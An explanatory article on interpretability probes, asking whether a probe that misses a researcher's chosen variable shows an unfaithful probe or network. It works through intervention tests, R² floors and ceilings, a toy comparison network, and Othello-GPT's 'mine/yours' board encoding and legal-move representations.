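# Are interpretability probes unfaithful when they miss a chosen ground-truth variable?

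## Probes, chosen variables and what "unfaithful" means

A probe is a small model trained to read a quantity out of a neural network's internal activity. Probes are a standard tool of interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, and neuroscientists use the same idea to decode what an animal sees or does from recordings of its brain. The researcher picks a quantity whose true value is available for every input, such as a word's part of speech, the contents of a square on a game board or a person's year of birth, and checks whether the probe recovers it. If it does, researchers usually conclude that the network "represents" the quantity. If it doesn't, or if editing the quantity in the network's activity doesn't change the output to match, they tend to call the probe or the network unfaithful.

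Calling a probe unfaithful because it misses a chosen variable assumes that the network uses that variable. But the researcher chose it before looking inside the network, and training rewards correct outputs however the network reaches them. Several internal quantities can often do the same job, so a mismatch can mean that the probe is poor, the network is deficient, or the researcher looked for the wrong variable. The probe's score alone isn't enough to tell which.

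### Activations, probes and scores

A neural network computes in layers, and each layer turns one list of numbers into the next. An activation is the list the network computes at one internal point for one input. In Meta's language model Llama-2-7B, the activation at a given layer and word position has 4,096 entries, so it is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. A direction in that space combines the entries, giving each a fixed weight.

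To build a probe, a researcher runs the network on thousands of inputs, saves the activations and labels each one with the true value of the chosen variable, the ground-truth quantity picked in advance. The researcher then trains the probe to predict that value from the activation, leaving the network itself unchanged. A linear probe predicts the value with a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant. A nonlinear probe is usually a small neural network with one or two hidden layers, and it can compute things that a weighted sum cannot, such as whether two entries have the same sign.

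If the variable is a category, the usual score is accuracy, the share of inputs that the probe gets right. If it is a number, the usual score is R²:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the probe) / (variance of the variable)

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the probe does no better than guessing the average every time.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews a disagreement among researchers about how powerful a probe should be. Some hold that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information an activation contains, but a complex probe can learn the task itself. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on randomly assigned labels, which a probe can only get right by memorising, and compared those scores with the scores on real labels. The gap tended to be wide for linear probes and narrow for nonlinear ones, so a nonlinear probe's high accuracy may come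 from memorising surface patterns. Other groups probed networks with random weights and still recovered a good deal of information. A linear probe avoids some of these problems, but it assumes a particular format and finds only information that the network represents along a direction.

### Two standards: decodability and intervention faithfulness

A variable is decodable if a probe of a stated kind can predict it from the activations. In early work, researchers treated high scores as evidence that the network had the information and low scores as evidence that it did not. Adi and colleagues, in a paper Belinkov quotes, were more cautious about low scores, though, and noted that the property might instead be "not encoded in a useful way".

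But decodability is a correlation. The researcher trains the probe after the network and separately from it, and the probe's score doesn't measure any effect on the network's output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a tiny network that takes three whole numbers i, j and k and computes the internal values i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output copies i + j + k and puts zero weight on the other two. A probe recovers i + j perfectly from the value that holds it, but overwriting that value with any other number leaves the output unchanged.

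Hence the stricter standard, intervention faithfulness, which Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, put into a formula. Let f be the chosen variable and let g be the function that gives the correct output for each value of f. The researcher edits the activation so that the represented value of f shifts by δf, lets the network finish its computation and records the output y′. The loss is

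E‖y′ − g(f + δf)‖²

which is the average squared distance between the output after the edit and the output that would be correct if f really had changed by δf. A probe direction with a low loss is intervention-faithful. A direction whose change leaves the output almost unchanged is inert, however well it decodes.

The loss immediately catches the i + j probe, but its weakness is that it depends on g. To write g, the researcher must already have decided that f is the quantity the output should depend on, and how. Suppose the network reaches correct answers through some other quantity q. An edit that shifts the reading of f then moves q by however much the edited direction happens to affect it, and the output changes with q, so the loss goes up. The loss would also go up for a network that did the task badly, and it can't distinguish the two cases. Emneby and colleagues avoid this problem in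 their language-model test by picking a variable for which earlier work had already found a working direction, so a failure there implicates the probe. Someone probing a new network for a new variable has no such guarantee.

A high loss can also come from a flawed edit. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) judge an edit by whether it fully changes the property it targets (completeness) and leaves other properties alone (selectivity). They tested several methods on BERT, an older language model from Google, using sentences like "the boy with the keys" followed by a missing verb. A good edit here changes the subject from singular to plural in the network's representation without affecting what is represented about the keys. The methods showed a tradeoff between completeness and selectivity, and none was reliable at every layer. The team needed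 further probes, trained on separate data, to measure either property, so their check also starts from variables that someone chose.

### The interchange intervention

Editing an activation by hand to raise or lower a probe's reading can push the activation to values that no real input produces. An interchange intervention limits that risk by copying values that the network computed itself. Geiger and colleagues explain the method with a network that adds three digits. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two digits, stores the sum at an internal location L, and then adds the third.

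1. Run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3). The output is 6.
2. Run it on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and save the activation at L.
3. Run the base input again, but overwrite the activation at L with the saved one. Let every later layer compute as usual.
4. Work out what the hypothesis predicts. L now holds 4 + 5, the third digit is still 3, so the output should be 12.
5. Compare, then repeat for many pairs of inputs.

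The wrong answers are informative too. An output of 6 would mean that L has no effect on the output. An output of 15 would suggest that L holds the sum of all three digits, and 9 would suggest that it holds only the first digit. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs in which the network's output matches the prediction. *PLOT* (2026) and many other papers report it as the main result of such a test.

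A researcher can also swap only the component along one direction and leave the rest of the base activation in place. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns which directions to swap so that the output follows a proposed variable.

Swaps are much more selective than probes. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT to judge the logical relation between sentences with many quantifiers and negations, then looked for where it computes the relation between the two object phrases. Probes found that relation at nearly every location tested, while swaps had the predicted effect at only a small number, and even there only on a subset of the examples.

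In this line of work, *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applies the term "faithful interpretation" to a causal model, relative to an alignment. The causal model is a proposed algorithm with named variables, and the alignment matches those variables to places in the network. On this usage, a failed test counts against the proposed algorithm and its alignment, but not yet against the network.

### Floors and ceilings

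Before anyone blames a probe or a network for a low score, it helps to know what score was possible. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, sets two reference points. The floor is the best R² obtainable from a declared set of simple inputs O, and the ceiling is the best R² obtainable from the full input I:

floor = 1 − E[Var(f | O)] / Var(f)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(f | I)] / Var(f)

The headroom is the gap between the floor and the ceiling. The informative number is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers, (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

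This changes how some scores look. For scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, Garg probed for a measure of how precisely each gene's expression can be estimated. On one dataset the probe reached 0.81, but sequencing depth alone gave 0.60, so the probe recovered 57% of the headroom. On another it reached only 0.57, but the floor was 0.13, so it recovered 52%, nearly the same share despite the much lower raw score. Garg also reexamined published probes that read the coordinates of places from Llama-2 models. The letter fragments in a place's name predict world coordinates with an R² of 0.61, and the probes recover 63 to 77% of what remains. For places within New York City, the floor is 0.33 and the published scores are 0.22 and 0.36, so little of either score can be credited to a map inside the model.

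The ceiling matters most when a probe misses a variable. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of several studies into one estimate, where the right weight for each study depends on a hidden amount of variation between studies. When the test data became noisier, the probe's R² for the total weight fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the noisier data revealed less about the hidden variation, and the share of headroom recovered rose from 78% to 82%. The network was doing as well as before with less information, although the drop in R² alone would suggest it had got worse. Garg says explicitly that none of this tests causal use. It only bounds how much a correlation can show before anyone intervenes.

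### A network that stores only a difference

The role of the chosen variable is easy to see in a network simple enough to work out by hand. The network receives two independent numbers, a and b, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and must output whether a > b. Internally it stores only d = a − b, and it outputs "yes" when d is positive, so it is always correct.

A researcher who pictures the task as "hold a, hold b, compare them" will probe for a. The stored value d has variance 2 and covariance 1 with a, so the best linear probe is 0.5d, and its R² is 1² / (1 × 2) = 0.5. Predicting a from b alone gives a floor of 0, and the ceiling is 1 because the input contains a. If both numbers follow a normal distribution, a nonlinear probe does no better, because d/2 is then the best possible guess of a from d. The probe therefore gets half of the available R², and more training data will not help.

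Suppose a = 0.2 and b = 1.0, so d = −0.8 and the network correctly outputs "no". The researcher then raises the decoded a by 0.6. If a itself had risen by 0.6, it would be 0.8, still below b, and the correct output would be "no". But the probe's reading is half of d, so raising the reading by 0.6 requires moving d by 1.2, from −0.8 to +0.4, which flips the output to "yes". By the loss above, the probe for a is unfaithful. With normally distributed inputs, the same edit wrongly flips the output for about 14% of pairs, those with d between −1.2 and −0.6.

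The edit would have given the right answer if it had moved d by 0.6, but the interchange intervention also fails, and it has no size to adjust. This intervention copies d from a source input into a base input. If the stored value were a, the network would then compare the source's a with the base's b. Instead, it compares the source's a with the source's b. For normally distributed inputs, the two comparisons agree in two thirds of pairs, compared with half by chance.

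The same probe passes every test if it is relabeled as a probe for d. Its R² is 1. Raising d by 0.6 takes it from −0.8 to −0.2, and the output stays "no", which is correct for that difference. Swaps always match the prediction. The network and the single direction in its activation space are the same as before, and only f and g have changed. The problem was already visible in the setup, because the correct output is a function of d alone, whereas g cannot be written for a without also knowing b.

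The variable d has three properties that recur in networks that miss a researcher's target. It is an invariant, since adding 5 to both inputs changes a but not d. It is a coarsening of the pair (a, b), because it merges all pairs with the same difference, such as (0.2, 1.0) and (3.2, 4.0). And it is a sufficient statistic for the task, a summary of the input that keeps everything relevant to the output. Garg's networks are a more practical example of this last property. If the variation between studies were known, the total weight and the weighted total of the results would together be a sufficient statistic, and a network could discard the individual results.

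Sufficient statistics are not unique. The sign of d contains less information than d but is also enough to determine the output, so an output test cannot show that the network needs the size of the difference, even though the network stores it. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a related example of a circuit that takes four bits, checks whether the first two match and whether the last two match, and then compares the results. The circuit can be described with a variable for each check, or with the first check and the final answer, because those two together determine the result of the second check. Each description can be translated into the other without loss, and a researcher who insists on one will call a circuit built to match the other unfaithful.

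### Four situations behind a miss

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways scientists talk about representation by whether an internal state carries information, whether the information is useful for the system's goals, whether it is in a usable format, and whether the system uses it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) has a similar set of conditions. Any of these can hold without the next, so the same disappointing result can have quite different causes.

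A probe may miss a variable because the network does not contain the information. The comparison network, for example, does not retain a + b, so no probe can find it. This is the only one of the four situations in which the network lacks something, and even here the absence is a fault only if the task requires the missing variable. Comparing a and b does not require their sum, but a network that also had to report the sum would be deficient without it. A network also cannot hold information it never received, so the researcher has to check that the input contained enough to determine the variable.

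The information may be present in a form that the probe cannot read. Baker and colleagues give the retina as the classic case. Its signals contain the identity of the object in view, but a weighted sum of those signals cannot recover it, and the brain needs several more stages of processing to make it explicit. In such cases the probe fails because it assumes the wrong format. A more flexible probe will find the information, but it may have computed the answer itself.

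A probe may read something that the network does not use. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision network to count the objects in an image and then moved activations between images with different counts. In the last layers, a probe reads the count with over 90% accuracy from the patches that contain objects, but replacing those patches' activations does not change the answer. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar result with a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google. They split the activations into many small features and ranked them by alignment with the probe and by effect on the output. The two lists overlapped by about 12%. Deleting features on both lists flipped the model's answer in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for features on the probe list alone. It is fair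 to call the probe unfaithful in such a case. The way a researcher fits a probe can determine whether it picks out a direction that has no effect on the output.

The network may instead solve the task with another variable, as the comparison network does. Then the problem is the choice of variable, not the probe or the network. An edit often reveals this. Editing along an inert direction leaves the output unchanged, but editing along a direction that carries another variable the network uses changes the output to a wrong value, in a pattern that the other variable predicts.

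Some real cases are ambiguous. In the middle layers of Huang and Chang's counting network, probes recover little of the count from an object's patch. Yet copying that patch from a two-object image onto the matching object in a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2. The patch might hold the count in a form that the probe cannot read, or it might hold something else that later layers turn into a count. Tests with more objects give some support to the second explanation, since copying patches from a three-object image into a one-object image raised the answer to 2 but never to 3. Huang and Chang call their account of the mechanism preliminary. The comparison network is also a mixed case, because it uses another variable and loses half the variance of a in the process.

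A badly chosen variable is the possibility that standard practice is worst at catching. Belinkov lists having to choose a property in advance as a drawback of probing in general, because it limits researchers to the labels in existing datasets and to properties they already believed were relevant to the task.

### What counts as a world model

The same issue arises in the debate over whether networks learn "world models". *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) defines a world model in terms of probing. Observing a world W produces the input X, which the network turns into an activation Z and then into an output. A world model is a simplified picture M of the world. A modelling function maps W to M, and a readout must map Z to the same M. Both functions must belong to classes of simple functions fixed beforehand, and the readout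 is typically a linear probe. For a robot vacuum cleaner, W is the living room and M might be the robot's position on a floor plan.

Further conditions keep the definition from being trivial. The model is learned if no equally simple function computes M directly from the input, and emergent if none computes it from the output. It is causal if M determines some aspect of the output that varies, and causally complete if M determines the whole output. The main example is a network that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews, in which a single unit turned out to track the writer's sentiment. Fixing that unit's value made the generated text positive or negative, depending on the value. The sentiment model is therefore causal, but not causally complete, because sentiment alone does not determine the next character.

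By these criteria the difference d is causally complete in the comparison network, but it isn't learned, since a − b is already a weighted sum of the inputs. The variable a fails earlier, at the readout. That failure doesn't count against d, because the definition requires only that some suitable M exists, not that it be the one a researcher had in mind. The researcher's expectations still matter when nobody can describe the world mathematically. For that case, Li and colleagues suggest admitting modelling functions that a person can understand, though they concede that this family is vague and has no full description. Probing for one M and failing to find it rules out only that member of the family.

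## Othello: black and white, mine and yours, and legal moves

In the best-known case of a probe missing its chosen variable but succeeding with a closely related one, researchers trained a network on transcripts of the board game Othello and looked inside it for the board position. Linear probes did badly at classifying discs as black or white, but on the same network they were almost perfect at classifying whether a disc belonged to the player about to move. Later experiments raised the possibility that such networks use only as much of the board as they need to tell which moves are legal.

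### The game and the network

Othello starts with two black and two white discs on the four centre squares of an 8×8 board, and Black moves first. A legal move places a disc on an empty square so that at least one opposing disc is trapped in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. All trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. A player with no legal move passes, and once neither player can move, whoever has more discs wins. A disc can flip many times in a game, so you can't read the current board directly from a record of who played where.

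In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a small eight-layer language model with activations of 512 entries. Its input lists squares, such as "A4", in the order the players filled them, and its task is to predict the next square. The input doesn't include the colours of the discs or the rules. It also doesn't include the geometry of the board, because each of the 60 playable squares starts out as an unrelated random vector. The main training set held 20 million games of legal moves chosen at random, without strategy, so the best possible prediction spreads its probability over the legal moves.

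The network's top choice was illegal 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% after. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy on games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Although this removed a quarter of all possible games, the error rate on the test games was only 0.02%.

### The probe that failed and the probe that worked

The natural variable to look for was the colour of each square: black, white or empty. Linear probes for it got at least 20.4% of squares wrong at every layer. The same probes got 26.7% wrong on a network with random weights, so training had apparently added little. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer got 1.7% wrong at its best layer, while its error on the random network stayed above 25%. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but that the representation appeared "nonlinear in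 an essential way".

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same trained network but labeled discs "mine" if they belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if they belonged to the other player. A linear probe for mine, yours or empty got 99.6% of squares right at its best layer. In the same comparison, the linear probe for black, white or empty reached 75.0%, and the nonlinear probe for those labels reached 98.7%.

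Later work supports this result. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained their own eight-layer network, and their probes were 75.8% accurate for colours and 99.5% accurate for owners. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) reports 99.4% accuracy for owners at the sixth of eight layers, over 58,000 positions.

The 75% is roughly what a probe would score if it could detect which squares are occupied but not their colour. Occupancy is easy to detect with a linear probe, because a played square never becomes empty again. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe separates empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy right after the first layer's attention step, which copies information between positions in the sequence. Averaged over a game, about half the squares are empty. A probe that gets those right and guesses the colour of the others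 at random scores about 50% + 25% = 75%. The 2022 linear probes scored only a little better, at 79.6%.

### Why owners and not colours

The rules explain the difference. Write s for the state of a square, with s = +1 for black, −1 for white and 0 for empty. Write t for the turn, with t = +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The owner label is then

m = s × t

which is +1 for mine, −1 for yours and 0 for empty. With Black to move, a black disc gives 1 × 1 = 1, so it is mine. With White to move, the same disc gives −1. Because t × t = 1, the formula also runs backwards: s = m × t, or in words, black = mine × turn.

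If we swap the colour of every disc and also the player to move, every s changes sign and so does t. The legal moves stay the same, because the rule only distinguishes the mover's discs from the opponent's. Every owner label m also stays the same, and these labels are enough to determine the legal moves without knowing whose turn it is. The colours alone are not enough, because Black and White have different legal moves on the same board. Similarly, the correct output of the comparison network that stored only a − b depended only on that difference. Hazineh and colleagues point out that the Othello network has to predict moves for Black and White alternately, so owner labels suit it better than the colours a human spectator would notice.

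Suppose the network stores m and t, each along its own direction. A linear probe for black would have to compute a score w₁m + w₂t + c that is positive for every black disc and negative for every white one. Four cases are possible for an occupied square:

- mine, Black to move (m = 1, t = 1): the disc is black
- yours, White to move (m = −1, t = −1): the disc is black
- mine, White to move (m = 1, t = −1): the disc is white
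- yours, Black to move (m = −1, t = 1): the disc is white

The scores of the two black cases sum to 2c, because the w₁ and w₂ terms cancel, and this sum must be positive. The scores of the two white cases also sum to 2c, but that sum must be negative, so no choice of weights can satisfy both conditions. If the four cases are equally common, colour has zero correlation with m and with t, and the best linear probe has an R² of 0 on occupied squares. If the network had stored colour in a separate direction, the linear colour probe would have found it.

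A nonlinear probe, however, can compute colour from m and t. The expression |m + t| − 1 equals +1 in both black cases, −1 in both white cases and 0 for an empty square, and computing it takes only two hidden units per square. The nonlinear colour probe could therefore have succeeded in 2022 even if the network represented the board linearly, because the probe could do the last multiplication itself. This is the standard worry about powerful probes.

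Each move adds one disc, so the number of occupied squares shows whose turn it is unless someone has passed, and m and t together determine every disc's colour. So m, unlike a − b, is not a lossy summary here. With owner labels, a single detector for the pattern "empty, then yours, then mine" along a diagonal works for both players, whereas a network working with colours would need one detector for Black's turns and another for White's.

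The behavior of the network's attention heads, which select the earlier moves to read from, fits this. Nanda and colleagues found heads that read only every second move, so at each turn they collect either the current player's moves or the opponent's. Hazineh and colleagues classified more than 99% of the heads in their network's third and fourth layers as "mine" or "theirs" heads. A head for "Black's moves" would have to keep reading the same moves regardless of whose turn it was.

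The linear probe failed in 2022 because of the variable chosen, not because of the network or the probe's training. Nanda and colleagues described the danger as one of "projecting our preconceptions", and illustrated it with gravity. If a neuron held the square of the distance between two objects, someone looking for distance would call that a nonlinear representation. But Newton's law uses the squared distance directly, so squared distance is the simpler variable for the computation.

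### Whether editing can decide between the two encodings

High probe accuracy alone doesn't show that the network uses the board, so both groups edited the network's representation of it. Li and colleagues took 1,000 positions and chose a new state for one square in each. They then adjusted the activation step by step, following the gradient of the nonlinear probe, so that the probe's output would match the altered board. They repeated this at each layer from the fourth onwards and let the network predict the next move. If the altered board had N legal moves, they took the network's N most probable moves and counted the illegal moves included and the legal ones left out.

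Without the edit, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors when compared with the altered board. The edit cut this to 0.12. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the error fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This drop is hard to explain if the network merely associates familiar sequences with familiar replies.

Nanda and colleagues used a much simpler edit. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", they added the linear probe's "mine" direction for that square to the activation at every layer. Errors fell from 2.72 with no edit to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the nonlinear colour probe. For emptying an occupied square, errors were 0.02 with the linear edit and 0.11 with the nonlinear one.

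We can't tell from the scores of 0.10 and 0.12 which encoding the network uses, because each test case holds the turn fixed, and the two encodings then lead to the same prediction. If Black is about to move, changing E6 from white to black is the same as changing it from yours to mine, so the altered board has the same legal moves under either description. Both probes are intervention-faithful, and the small gap between them could come from differences between the editing methods, including which layers they change.

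The form of the successful edit is better evidence than its score. Since s = m × t, making a square "more black" means raising m when Black is about to move and lowering it when White is. The gradient method computes a new direction for each activation, so it can reverse direction when the turn changes without anyone noticing. The linear method works while adding the same vector regardless of whose turn it is, which no single vector for "black" could do in a network that stores owners. A more direct test would flip the network's internal record of the turn without changing the squares. The network's predictions should hardly change if it computes legal moves from owner labels, but they should switch to the other player's moves if it uses colours and the turn. The edits described here change the squares but not the turn, so they don't test this.

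The owner labels still leave some choice about how to describe the variable. A set of linear probes treats the board as 192 directions, one for each of three labels on each of 64 squares. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) fits a more structured probe, with one vector per square, one vector per label and a rule for combining them. This probe matched the linear probes' 99% accuracy with 57.5% as many parameters, and the 192 directions can be recovered from those parameters. Edits based on either description brought the errors close to zero, even with several squares changed at once. Editing tests therefore support "192 features" and "64 squares filled with three kinds of content" equally well.

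The network also uses at least one variable that nobody had looked for in advance. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe can read which discs the latest move flipped. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one such disc reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49. They had not expected this, because the network has only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves, so it cannot build the board by applying one set of flips after another.

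However, a probe can read the board from a network that does not use that information to predict moves. Hazineh and colleagues trained networks with as little as one layer and one attention head. The smallest played legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could read owner labels from one-layer networks about as well as from the first layer of the large ones. But editing the board along the probe's directions in a one-layer network did not move its predictions towards those for the new board. In the eight-layer network, edits to a single layer worked best in the middle layers and had no effect in the last two, although the probe's accuracy was near its peak there. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the network has already used the board information by then.

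### Floors, and networks that play several games

Garg reexamined the Othello probes against a floor, the score available from simple features of the input. Here, features that record which player placed each disc but leave out flips give 80% accuracy for colours. The linear colour probe scores 74% in this reanalysis, below the floor, so its score is no evidence that the network tracks flips. For owner labels, the floor is 81%, but the linear probe reaches 99%. That is 92% of the possible improvement from the floor to the ceiling, which is 100% because the moves determine the board.

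Garg's nonlinear colour probe recovered only 45% of the possible improvement, an accuracy of about 89%. The earlier studies had reached 98%. This gap is not surprising if the nonlinear probe has to learn a multiplication for each square, because its score then depends on how well it is trained as well as on what the network contains.

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) asked whether the encoding depends on the rules of Othello. They trained networks of the same size on variants of the game, separately and in pairs. In one variant, NoMidFlip, only the two outermost trapped discs flip. In another, DelFlank, trapped discs disappear, and a move is legal if it touches one of the mover's own discs. Linear probes for mine, yours and empty worked for every variant.

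In the networks trained on two games, they also edited the board of one game with the probe directions of the other. This worked nearly as well as using the matching probe, even for standard Othello and DelFlank, whose probe directions were only moderately similar (an average cosine of about 0.67, where 1 would mean identical directions). They conclude that the network keeps one shared board and resolves conflicts between the rules separately. In the network trained on Othello and NoMidFlip, for instance, a small group of components in the fourth and fifth layers determines which rules apply.

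Owner labels work across all these games, as the colour-swap argument predicts, but this is a weak test because every variant preserves the symmetry by defining legality in terms of the mover's discs and the opponent's. A game in which Black and White followed different rules would be a stronger test. Legal moves would then depend on colour as well as ownership, so a network should benefit from keeping the turn and the owner labels together.

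The paired networks also include a case where training gave almost no reason to keep the missing variable. Some sequences of moves are legal in both Othello and DelFlank but lead to different boards. Chawla and colleagues expect only about 19 of 20 million random DelFlank games to remain ambiguous at move 10, so a long ambiguous sequence is much more likely to come from Othello. The DelFlank probe is very accurate on ordinary DelFlank games but drops to about 67% on these sequences, while the Othello probe stays at about 99%. Steering the second layer towards DelFlank raised the DelFlank probe's accuracy to 77%. The rules still define the DelFlank board in these cases, but the network has mostly discarded it.

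### A coarser candidate: the set of legal moves

Labeling squares by owner settles how the network encodes the board, but not whether it needs to encode the whole board. Two different boards can offer the same legal moves, so the set of legal moves is a coarsening of the board. Since training rewards only predicting the next move, a network could in principle ignore every difference between boards that doesn't change that set.

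Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for such merging with what they call an inductive bias probe. It doesn't read activations. It tests how a trained network generalises when it has to learn something new from very little data:

1. Collect move sequences and work out which board each one leads to.
2. Toss a coin for every board and label it 0 or 1. Sequences that lead to the same board get the same label.
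3. Fine-tune the network, that is, continue its training briefly, on 100 labelled sequences.
4. Record the label it predicts for other sequences.
5. Repeat with new coin tosses, 100 times in all.

If the network generalises by board, it should treat two sequences alike when they lead to the same board and should have no tendency to treat them alike otherwise. Two numbers measure this:

R-IB = P(same prediction | same board)

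D-IB = 1 − P(same prediction | different boards)

R-IB stands for inductive bias towards respecting state and D-IB for inductive bias towards distinguishing state. The researchers rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both are needed because a network that always predicts 1 respects every state and distinguishes none. The formulas depend only on whether boards are equal, so labelling the discs by colour or by owner gives the same result.

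They applied this to five kinds of network, each trained on Othello transcripts until almost all its top predictions were legal. RNNs and LSTMs are older designs that carry a running memory from move to move, and Mamba and Mamba-2 are newer designs that also do this. The transformer is the same type of network as Othello-GPT but larger, with 12 layers. The table gives Vafa and colleagues' Othello results. "Untrained" means fine-tuning started from random weights.

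| Network | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, trained | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, trained | D-IB, boards with same legal moves | D-IB, boards with different legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 | 0.521 | 0.798 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 | 0.485 | 0.729 |
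| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

Training the transformer on a set of 20 million Othello games left its R-IB unchanged and lowered its D-IB from 0.843 to 0.624. By this measure, the trained network generalised by board no better than one with random weights. In the other four networks, training raised R-IB and lowered D-IB.

The last two columns test the idea of merging by splitting the pairs of different boards according to whether their legal moves are the same. Every network treats boards with the same legal moves as more alike, and the gap is always statistically significant. Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned networks to output the board. Even when the predicted board was wrong, its legal moves often matched those of the true board, so the networks seemed to recover enough of the board to play legally.

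The networks are biased towards legal moves, but this merging explains little of the shortfall in D-IB. If the networks kept only the set of legal moves, D-IB would be 0 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves (fifth column) and 1 for pairs with different legal moves (sixth column). The transformer scores 0.458 and 0.625. Its overall D-IB, which averages over both kinds of pair, is 0.624, so pairs with the same legal moves can make up only about 1% of the sample. Almost all of the shortfall therefore comes from boards whose legal moves differ.

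The absolute scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. With 10 labelled examples instead of 100, the transformer scores 0.862 on R-IB and 0.363 on D-IB. With 500, it scores 0.578 and 0.853. With more examples, it separates sequences more, including ones it should treat alike.

### The lattice, where the full state can be deduced

A simpler experiment in the same paper shows what can be concluded from a low score. A marker starts at position 1 on a line of five positions. Each token moves it left, moves it right or leaves it in place. All three tokens are legal at every position, except that moving left is illegal at position 1 and moving right is illegal at position 5. Grouping positions by their legal moves therefore merges 2, 3 and 4, which reduces the five states to three groups.

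The top prediction was always a legal move for all five kinds of network. The transformer still scored only 0.483 on R-IB and 0.677 on D-IB, while the LSTM did best, with 0.782 and 0.921. The networks again merged positions with the same legal moves to some degree. The transformer's D-IB was 0.626 for positions with the same legal moves and 0.710 for positions with different ones.

But the RNN and the LSTM cannot be storing only the three groups, because their running memory is their only record of the past. From position 2, three moves to the right are legal, and from position 4 only one is. A network that merged the two positions in its memory would have no record of how many moves to the right remained, and it would soon predict an illegal one. To play without errors, the network has to distinguish all five positions in its memory. A D-IB below 1 therefore shows that a distinction has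 less influence on what the network learns next from a hundred examples, not that the network lacks the distinction. A low R-IB is likewise compatible with a memory that holds both the position and some trace of how the marker got there.

A transformer is under less pressure to keep information that the next move doesn't require, because it can recompute the position from all the earlier moves each time. Training can still lead it to keep some. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) attributes Othello-GPT's representation of squares that don't affect the current legal moves to two effects of training. A network can compute something at one move because it will help with a later one, and circuits that are useful in some positions also run in others where they are not. The paper attributes the bias towards legal moves to the remaining part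 of the training signal, which directly rewards features useful for the next prediction.

### Evidence for a full board

Other results from Vafa and colleagues are evidence against the idea that the network keeps only the legal moves. They fine-tuned a transformer trained on Othello, and trained another from random weights, on three new tasks that depend on the board: which colour has more discs, whether Black has more discs in the top half than in the bottom half, and whether Black has more discs along the edges. Boards with the same legal moves can differ in all these respects. The transformer trained on Othello reached 95.6%, 96.5% and 99.6% on the three tasks, compared with 75.4%, 85.5% and 96.7% for the one that started from random weights. Training on legal moves evidently gave the network information about the board that helps with tasks where legality is irrelevant.

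The edits to Othello-GPT also suggest that its middle layers represent the board. Changing the representation of one square in those layers makes the model predict the legal moves of the new board, even when that board cannot occur in play. This edit would not be possible if the layers held only a set of legal moves, because they would have no representation of an individual square to change.

Individual neurons show how the network uses the board state to predict legal moves. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, fitted small decision trees that predict a neuron's activity from the owner labels, the latest move and the latest flips. The trees predicted the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 (counting from 0) with an R² above 0.7. Many of the neurons respond to a pattern that makes a particular move legal, such as an empty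 square followed by a "yours" square and then a "mine" square along a diagonal.

Singh and colleagues then switched off the neurons for one such pattern. Excluding squares near the centre, they found that the probability of the move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.76% of positions where a different pattern did. The effect is specific but far from complete, and they infer that other mechanisms also contribute. They gave the trees only owner labels, so their result doesn't compare owner labels with colour labels.

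These results suggest that the network computes the legal moves from the board. The middle layers represent the board, later neurons check it for patterns, and the end of the network has to represent the legal moves because they are its output. The legal moves would then be readily available near the output for fine-tuning to use, which may be why the inductive bias probe detects traces of them.

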